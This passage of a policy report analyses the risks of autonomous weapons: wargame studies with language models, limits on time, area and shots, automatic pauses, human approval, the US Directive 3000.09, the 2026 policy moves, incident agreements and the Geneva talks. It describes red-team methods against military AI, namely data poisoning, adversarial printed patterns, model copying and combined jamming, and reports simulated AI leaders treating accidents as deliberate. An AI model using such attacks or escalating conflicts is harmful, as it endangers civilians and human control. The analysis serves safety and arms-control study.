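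The models were less erratic than that last figure suggests. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every question would give five identical answers to only about 44% of them. It would give at least four identical answers to about 84% of questions, but the actual figure was 67%. The models must therefore have been fairly consistent on some questions and close to evenly divided on others. An official who asks such a question only once cannot tell which kind it is.

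Repeating a simulation measures this inconsistency but does not remove a bias that all the runs share, a criticism League and Dawson make of studies that rely on repeated runs. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a US think tank, used GPT-5.1 to simulate a war over Taiwan 100 times for each of several sets of conditions. If half of 100 runs end in a Chinese victory, the model's long-run rate is probably between 40% and 60%, but the chance of a Chinese victory in a real war could lie well outside that range.

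### From simulated leaders to weapons

In these simulations, the models make the decisions of a president or an adviser, and none of them controls a weapon. A drone that homes in on a truck does not weigh its country's reputation or bluff about its intentions. Payne's 95% figure therefore provides almost no evidence about how often such a drone would attack the wrong object or how two swarms would react to each other.

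The studies are more relevant to the people who decide what happens after a weapon has fired. Payne told Axios that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but said models already advise human strategists. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 shows how a chatbot's mistake can reach armed forces. A model that treats accidents as deliberate, as Payne's models did, could make the victim of a mistaken strike more likely to retaliate.

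How much the likelihood rises depends on whether officials follow the advice, and games between models cannot test that. A researcher could test it by giving human teams the same crisis and showing a model's recommendation to a randomly chosen group of them. The difference between the teams with and without the recommendation would measure the effect of the advice. As with the CSIS games, detecting a moderate effect would require hundreds of teams.

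The results also go out of date quickly. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne used, and Vals AI's targeting tests found that a newer version of a model can behave very differently from an older one. A government that wants to know how its AI adviser behaves would have to test the exact version it uses, with its own instructions.

Turn-based games also leave out speed, the feature of autonomous weapons that worries people most. In Payne's simulation, nothing happens until both sides finish thinking, however long they take, so neither can lose by waiting for approval while a missile is in the air. A deadline of 15 turns creates pressure, but it doesn't force a side to decide within eight seconds.

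### What a direct test would need

A study of opposing autonomous weapons would have to run their control software, or something close to it, on both sides. The two programs should come from separate teams that have not seen each other's work, as in a real war. The drone-swarm simulations by Jung and colleagues ran such software on only one side.

The simulation would also need a continuous clock and imperfect sensors. Researchers could then introduce a single error, such as a false launch warning, and record how many shots followed, how long the firing lasted and whether it stopped by itself. They would repeat this with different distances, numbers of weapons and rules for returning fire. This would measure both sides' response rates directly.

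To measure what human control contributes, the researchers would repeat the same errors with automatic fire, with a person who can stop the weapons, and with a person who must approve each shot. Real people would have to fill these roles at full speed. They should not know when an error is coming, because operators who expect false alarms will catch more of them than operators who have watched an empty screen for six hours.

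Runaway exchanges may be rare, so the automatic version would need many runs. If none of 3,000 independent runs produced one, the rate in the simulator would probably be below one in 1,000. The researchers would then have to check the simulator against real vehicles on a test range, using harmless signals in place of shots. Without that, all 3,000 runs could share the same mistake, such as a sensor model that never confuses chaff with a missile.

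A final stage would use human players again. Acting as the two governments, they would receive what real leaders would have after such a clash: their own side's records, a list of casualties and the enemy's denial. Their choices would show whether people tend to stop a fight that machines have begun. Tested software would supply the number of shots and casualties, instead of the organisers' guesses.

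## Safeguards in design, testing, command and diplomacy

Nobody can list in advance every fault that an enemy might find or cause. Some safeguards work without such a list because they limit how much damage any fault can do. Others make a fault less likely, or help governments deal with an unintended attack afterwards. Each has a drawback, usually reduced military effectiveness, and an enemy who knows about a safeguard may be able to exploit it.

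### Limits on time, area, targets and shots

Suppose an army sends a drone to find rocket launchers, and a fault makes its software mistake farm tractors for them. The drone carries four missiles and can fly for three hours, searching half a square kilometre per minute. In that time it can search 90 square kilometres. If there is an average of one tractor per 10 square kilometres, it would come across about nine and almost certainly fire all four missiles at them.

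Another drone has the same fault but is limited to one shot, 20 minutes and 5 square kilometres. If the tractors are scattered at random, there is a 39% chance that its search area contains at least one. The limits therefore cut the average number of wrong attacks from four to about 0.4. The table shows the effect of each limit on its own.

| Limits on the drone | Area it could search | Tractors there, on average | Wrong attacks, on average |
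|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 km² | 9 | 4.0 |
| One shot | 90 km² | 9 | 1.0 |
| 20 minutes | 10 km² | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 km² | 5 km² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 5 km² | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The area limit has most of the effect here, but only because the example assumes that the tractors don't move. A drone that circled the same 5 square kilometres for three hours would also encounter any tractors that drove in, so the time limit matters more than it appears to from the table.

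The limits also make the drone much less useful, because the army would need 18 restricted drones to search the original 90 square kilometres. If it launched them together, the fault would cause about seven wrong attacks, more than the single unrestricted drone could make with its four missiles. The limits help only if commanders find out what one drone has hit before they launch the next. They could then stop after the first destroyed tractor, but the whole search could take six hours instead of three.

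Scharre thinks the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled settings. His example is attacks on military vehicles or vessels where no civilians are present, such as under the sea.

False navigation signals can defeat an area limit, but a timer with its own clock does not depend on the drone's position. At 25 metres per second, a drone that stops after 20 minutes cannot get more than 30 km from its launch point in still air, whatever position its navigation system reports. A small battery is even harder to defeat because a software fault cannot add to its capacity. When the time runs out, the drone should disarm its warhead before landing so that it does not leave a live bomb on the ground.

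Restricting an autonomous weapon to certain types of target reduces misidentification, particularly if few civilian objects resemble those types. Warships, for example, have fewer civilian lookalikes than trucks. But the enemy can switch to types the weapon is not permitted to attack, and the restriction does not help if the software mistakes a tractor for a permitted target.

### Automatic pauses

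A weapon could have a rule that stops automatic fire after a certain number of shots in a short time, similar to the circuit breakers, or automatic trading pauses, that US regulators introduced after the flash crash. This would help against runaway exchanges of fire and faults that repeat before anyone notices.

In an earlier example, ten faulty air-defence batteries made 60 wrong attacks in two minutes. If each battery paused after four shots, they would make 40. If the batteries shared a counter that paused all of them after eight shots in total, the firing would stop after about 16 seconds. But the shared counter needs a communication link, which an enemy could jam.

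An army can break a loop by pausing its own weapons, because the loop needs both sides to keep reacting. In the earlier example, ten accidental shots from side A started an exchange that grew until the ammunition ran out. B's weapons return 0.8 shots for each one they receive, so if A's weapons pause after those ten shots, B's fire eight in reply and the automatic exchange ends. Side A has to accept eight shots without replying, which a government might do to avoid a war but would be much less willing to do during one.

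An enemy could also trigger the pause on purpose. Suppose a ship's defences stop for 60 seconds after four shots. The enemy sends four decoys, then a missile that appears at 25 km just as the pause begins. At 300 metres per second, the missile would reach the ship about 23 seconds after the pause ends. To hit the missile at least 4 km away, as in the earlier example, the ship would have to launch an interceptor within five seconds of the pause ending. A missile flying at 900 metres per second would hit the ship during the pause. A real mass attack would also trigger the pause, when the ship most needs rapid fire.

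A better design would switch the weapon from automatic fire to human approval instead of disabling it. The crew could still shoot, though given the earlier timings, they might have only a few seconds for each decision. Commanders could set a low threshold for this switch in a crisis and a higher one once fighting has begun.

### Different software in the same fleet

An army can reduce common-mode failure by giving its weapons different software. Suppose it divides 1,000 drones equally among four programs, each with a separate flaw that makes all its drones attack the wrong target on one day in 1,000. The average is one wrong attack a day, the same as if every drone ran one such program. A bad day usually brings 250 wrong attacks instead of 1,000, but bad days come almost four times as often because there are four flaws instead of one.

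An enemy would have to find a separate way to exploit each program, unless the same trick works on several. That might often be the case, since the decals that Shrestha and colleagues designed for use against one network also partly worked against another.

Programmers who work separately also tend to make similar mistakes. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that different people wrote from the same specification for a simple anti-missile launch decision. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Drones that share training images, labels or a type of camera could have the same problem, so varying only their code would do little to prevent them from failing together.

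Variety is also expensive, because the army has to develop, test and repair four programs instead of one, and check how drones with different programs behave when they fly together. If the budget is fixed, each program would receive less testing. Variety is therefore most worthwhile for large fleets, where a shared flaw could do the most damage.

### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each attack limits how often an error can repeat and helps in situations the designers did not foresee. Automation bias weakens this protection, so the person needs information that does not come from the weapon's own classification.

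Approval also takes time and usually needs a radio link, though last-mile autonomy reduces the dependence on the link. If software takes over for the last 500 metres and the drone flies at 50 metres per second, the person's last chance to decide comes ten seconds before impact. Someone might walk up to the target in that time, but the drone will rarely end up attacking a different kind of object. If a person instead approves an area 20 minutes before the drone arrives, they know little about what will be there when it does.

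Scharre recommends combining people and automation wherever possible, with software providing speed and reliability and people providing flexibility. This suits most attacks on vehicles and buildings, but not the defence of a ship against a very fast missile, when there may be no time for a person to approve each shot.

### Testing against an opponent who adapts

An ordinary test measures how often a weapon fails in situations the testers have chosen, but an enemy can keep trying until something works. Suppose a detector resists 95% of the tricks in a test. If an enemy tries 50 new tricks, each with an independent 5% chance of success, there is a 92% chance that at least one works. Testers should therefore also report how much time, money and access an attacking team needed before it succeeded.

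DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to create a red team, which plays the enemy and attacks AI-enabled ground and air vehicles under realistic conditions. The team's methods include corrupting a system's training data (data poisoning), placing printed patterns in view of its cameras, and copying a model by querying it. The programme also covers cyberattacks and electronic warfare, so the team can combine methods as a real enemy would. For example, it could jam a drone's navigation to make it rely on its camera, then show the camera a misleading pattern.

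DARPA does not appear to have published results from SABER. It has good reason to keep the details secret, since an enemy could learn from them which attacks work, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the programme has made any weapon safer.

A red team's failure to find a weakness is only limited evidence that none exists, as the experiments with Go showed. The tests also become less useful whenever the weapon's software or the enemy's methods change. An army that updates its drones every month would need a permanent red team with the authority to delay updates.

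Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that a weapon validated only in temperate Europe may perform badly in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical scenes. Repeatedly adjusting the weapon to improve its results on one test range can make this worse. They also argue that the difficulty of testing such weapons in peacetime could tempt governments to look for conflicts in which to try them. No binding international standards govern how states validate these weapons, and existing certification procedures were developed for conventional systems.

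### What the US directive requires

The current version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets rules on most of these points. It aims to reduce both the probability and the consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It requires weapons to work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Those that use AI must also withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing.

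Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it has to stop or request further input from the operator. A drone with no radio link can't send a request, so it has to stop. But the directive sets no numerical limits, so the drone in the example could search 90 square kilometres for three hours and still satisfy this rule if its commander intended that.

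Designers must also protect weapons against tampering and make the controls understandable. Operators need to see which actions the weapon will take by itself and how to switch them off. A clear display of this might have prevented the shot at Nathan White's F/A-18 in 2003, if Hawley's account is right.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials considered. This rule is sensible because a weapon can become unsafe without any change to its software.

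The review does not apply to supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, provided that they select objects and not people as targets. This description seems to fit the Patriot and the Phalanx in their automatic modes, which have the best-documented accidents. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing requirements.

The whole directive also excludes unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons, so other rules would have to cover rapid reactions between automated cyber systems.

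It is hard to tell how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the US Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review since it was introduced in 2012. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The lack of known cases could mean that the review discouraged risky projects, that developers designed weapons to fit the exceptions, or that the Pentagon kept its reviews secret.

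### An update that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so it is unclear whether the directive has changed.

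The Pentagon may have updated the directive without announcing it. It made an unannounced revision to its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. The doctrine now describes systems in which AI can start an action while a person monitors it. Previously, a person started the action. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI's results without human control.

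The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI, and the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes its requirement that systems respect the chain of command. But its main purpose is to speed up the military's use of AI. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the definitions of autonomous weapons need an update because people cannot agree on what the term means.

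Congress could write some safeguards into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require a way for operators to stop a weapon and records of how it selected its targets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses are especially valuable because near misses are far more common than disasters and usually nobody investigates them. The draft would put the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking weapons against adaptive opponents, but the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

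The bill's future is uncertain. The House passed its version in July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's that month in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. Negotiators have since been working on a final text, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports.

The Pentagon is under pressure to field weapons faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it wants the new command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of anti-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says lawyers should normally finish reviewing such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information.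 Commanders must weigh the dangers of both delaying and using the system.

Delay can kill people if drones attack a base that has no defence against them. But Hegseth's order also prevents the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. The safety of this rule depends on whether officials count a new enemy trick as a material change.

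### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Safeguards that one state adopts alone cannot determine how its weapons will interact with a rival's. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, especially at sea and in the air. Their model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft.

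The 1972 agreement required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. It did not limit the number or type of warships. The two navies also met privately every year to discuss incidents. The agreement didn't stop every confrontation. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet waters.

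A version for autonomous systems could set a minimum distance between uncrewed boats and other vessels, require the boats to show that they are operating autonomously, and forbid them to point weapons at another ship in peacetime. Programmers would have to translate these rules into code, which is harder for "avoid provocative manoeuvres" than for "stay 500 metres away". The states would also need a rule for what happens to a drone that breaks down. In December 2016, a Chinese naval vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later, after a diplomatic protest.

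Such an agreement would mainly address inadvertent escalation and unexpected reactions between opposing systems. It would not prevent a weapon from mistaking an airliner for a missile. Its drawback is that published rules make the weapons more predictable, which an enemy can exploit. If autonomous boats always turn away at 500 metres, for example, fishing boats could herd them out of an area. In peacetime, avoiding a collision matters more than this drawback, and states could suspend the rules if war broke out.

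Other states can see whether a boat keeps its distance without inspecting its software, so an incidents agreement is much easier to verify than a ban on particular kinds of autonomy. A rival could still claim that a deliberate approach was a malfunction, but the other states would notice at the annual meetings if its boats malfunctioned suspiciously often.

### A channel for incidents between Washington and Beijing

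The United States announced in September 2026 that it and China would have a channel for AI incidents. If the channel covers military accidents, a government could use it after an unintended attack to explain quickly that it did not mean to shoot. In the illustrative formula for unintended wars, this would lower the chance that the victim reads the attack as deliberate. If that chance fell from 10% to 5% and nothing else changed, the expected interval between wars would double from 25 years to 50.

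The channel would not prevent the attack, and it would be far too slow to stop two automatic batteries that empty their launchers in half a minute. It could, however, affect what the governments do next.

A hotline is useful only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular test calls can at least show that a line works and that somebody is on duty. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have long exchanged test messages every hour.

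A government that receives a call also has to decide whether to believe it. An explanation is more convincing if it comes with evidence, such as a navigation log or the order to cease fire, but this may reveal how the weapon works. The two governments could agree in advance on the minimum information to share, such as the type of weapon, its launch time, whether others are still in the air and whether they can be recalled. The last two details matter most in the first minutes, because the victim needs to know whether more attacks are coming.

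### The Geneva talks

The widest negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In early September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The group did not decide whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

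Hindustan Times reported that the experts' text was still unpublished in late October. Public accounts do not explain what it requires on predictability or reliability. A useful text would treat these as separate requirements. A drone that attacks every white truck is predictable but not reliable at finding military targets. If a drone is right 99% of the time, it is fairly reliable, but it may be unpredictable if nobody knows what causes its errors. Even a weapon that is both predictable and reliable in ordinary tests may still behave badly once an enemy starts looking for its weaknesses.

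In an earlier report, from 2023, the experts endorsed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation. These are the same kinds of limit as in the example of the drone and the tractors, though the report set no numbers.

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. They gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak.

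Treaty supporters had wanted more. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a vote by a UN General Assembly committee. Supporters argue that armies already use these weapons and that restrictions will become harder to agree on once armies depend on the weapons.

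The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, while the United States has preferred non-binding commitments, such as the political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023. Their position has some merit, since existing law prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and a ban that rivals could secretly break might put states that obey it at a disadvantage. But existing law does not specify how long an autonomous weapon may search for a target or how an army should test it, so two armies can both claim to comply while taking very different risks.

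The convention's parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a protocol, as Khaama Press notes. The supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties changed the behaviour of many states, but the United States and Russia joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could protect civilians in the countries that joined, but it would do much less to prevent dangerous interactions between the weapons of major powers that stayed outside.

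### What a rival could check

Most limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify because they exist only in software. Hindustan Times points out that investigators may have to examine the wreckage after a strike to tell a drone with last-mile autonomy from one that picks its own target. Even then, the software would have to survive the explosion in readable form. The table shows what another state could observe from outside.

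| Measure | What a rival could observe | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One shot per weapon | How many missiles the weapon can carry | How many weapons the army will launch |
| 20-minute limit | The size of the battery or fuel tank | The setting of a software timer |
| Area limit | The flight path, if radar can follow it | The boundaries in the program |
| Limit on target types | What the weapon hits | What else it would have attacked |
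| Automatic pause | A halt in firing | Whether software or a person caused it |
| Varied software | Differences in behaviour, after long observation | The code and training data |
| Human approval | An antenna and radio traffic | Whether a person approved the attack |
| Testing by a red team | Tests the owner chooses to show | Failures it chooses to conceal |
| Rules for incidents | Distances and manoeuvres | Whether a violation was deliberate |
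| Incident channel | Whether anyone answers | Whether the explanation is true |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Declarations and national laws | Software that a state can change later |

Physical limits are the easiest to verify. A treaty could restrict the endurance of autonomous drones or the number of missiles they carry, and inspectors could check both without reading any code. But a state could evade these limits by replacing the batteries after the inspection or by launching more drones.

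In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to check human control of weapons. The weapon's owner would record each attack, including the operator's decision, and calculate a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from the record. Changing even one character of the record would produce a different hash. The owner would give the hash to an international body straight away but keep the record secret. If someone later questioned an attack, the owner would have to produce a record that matched the hash.

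This would prevent the owner from rewriting the record after an investigation began, without forcing it to reveal every attack. It would not prove that the original record was true or that the owner had reported every attack. It would also work badly for drones that fly without a radio and destroy themselves, because the record of the software's choices would usually be lost in the explosion.
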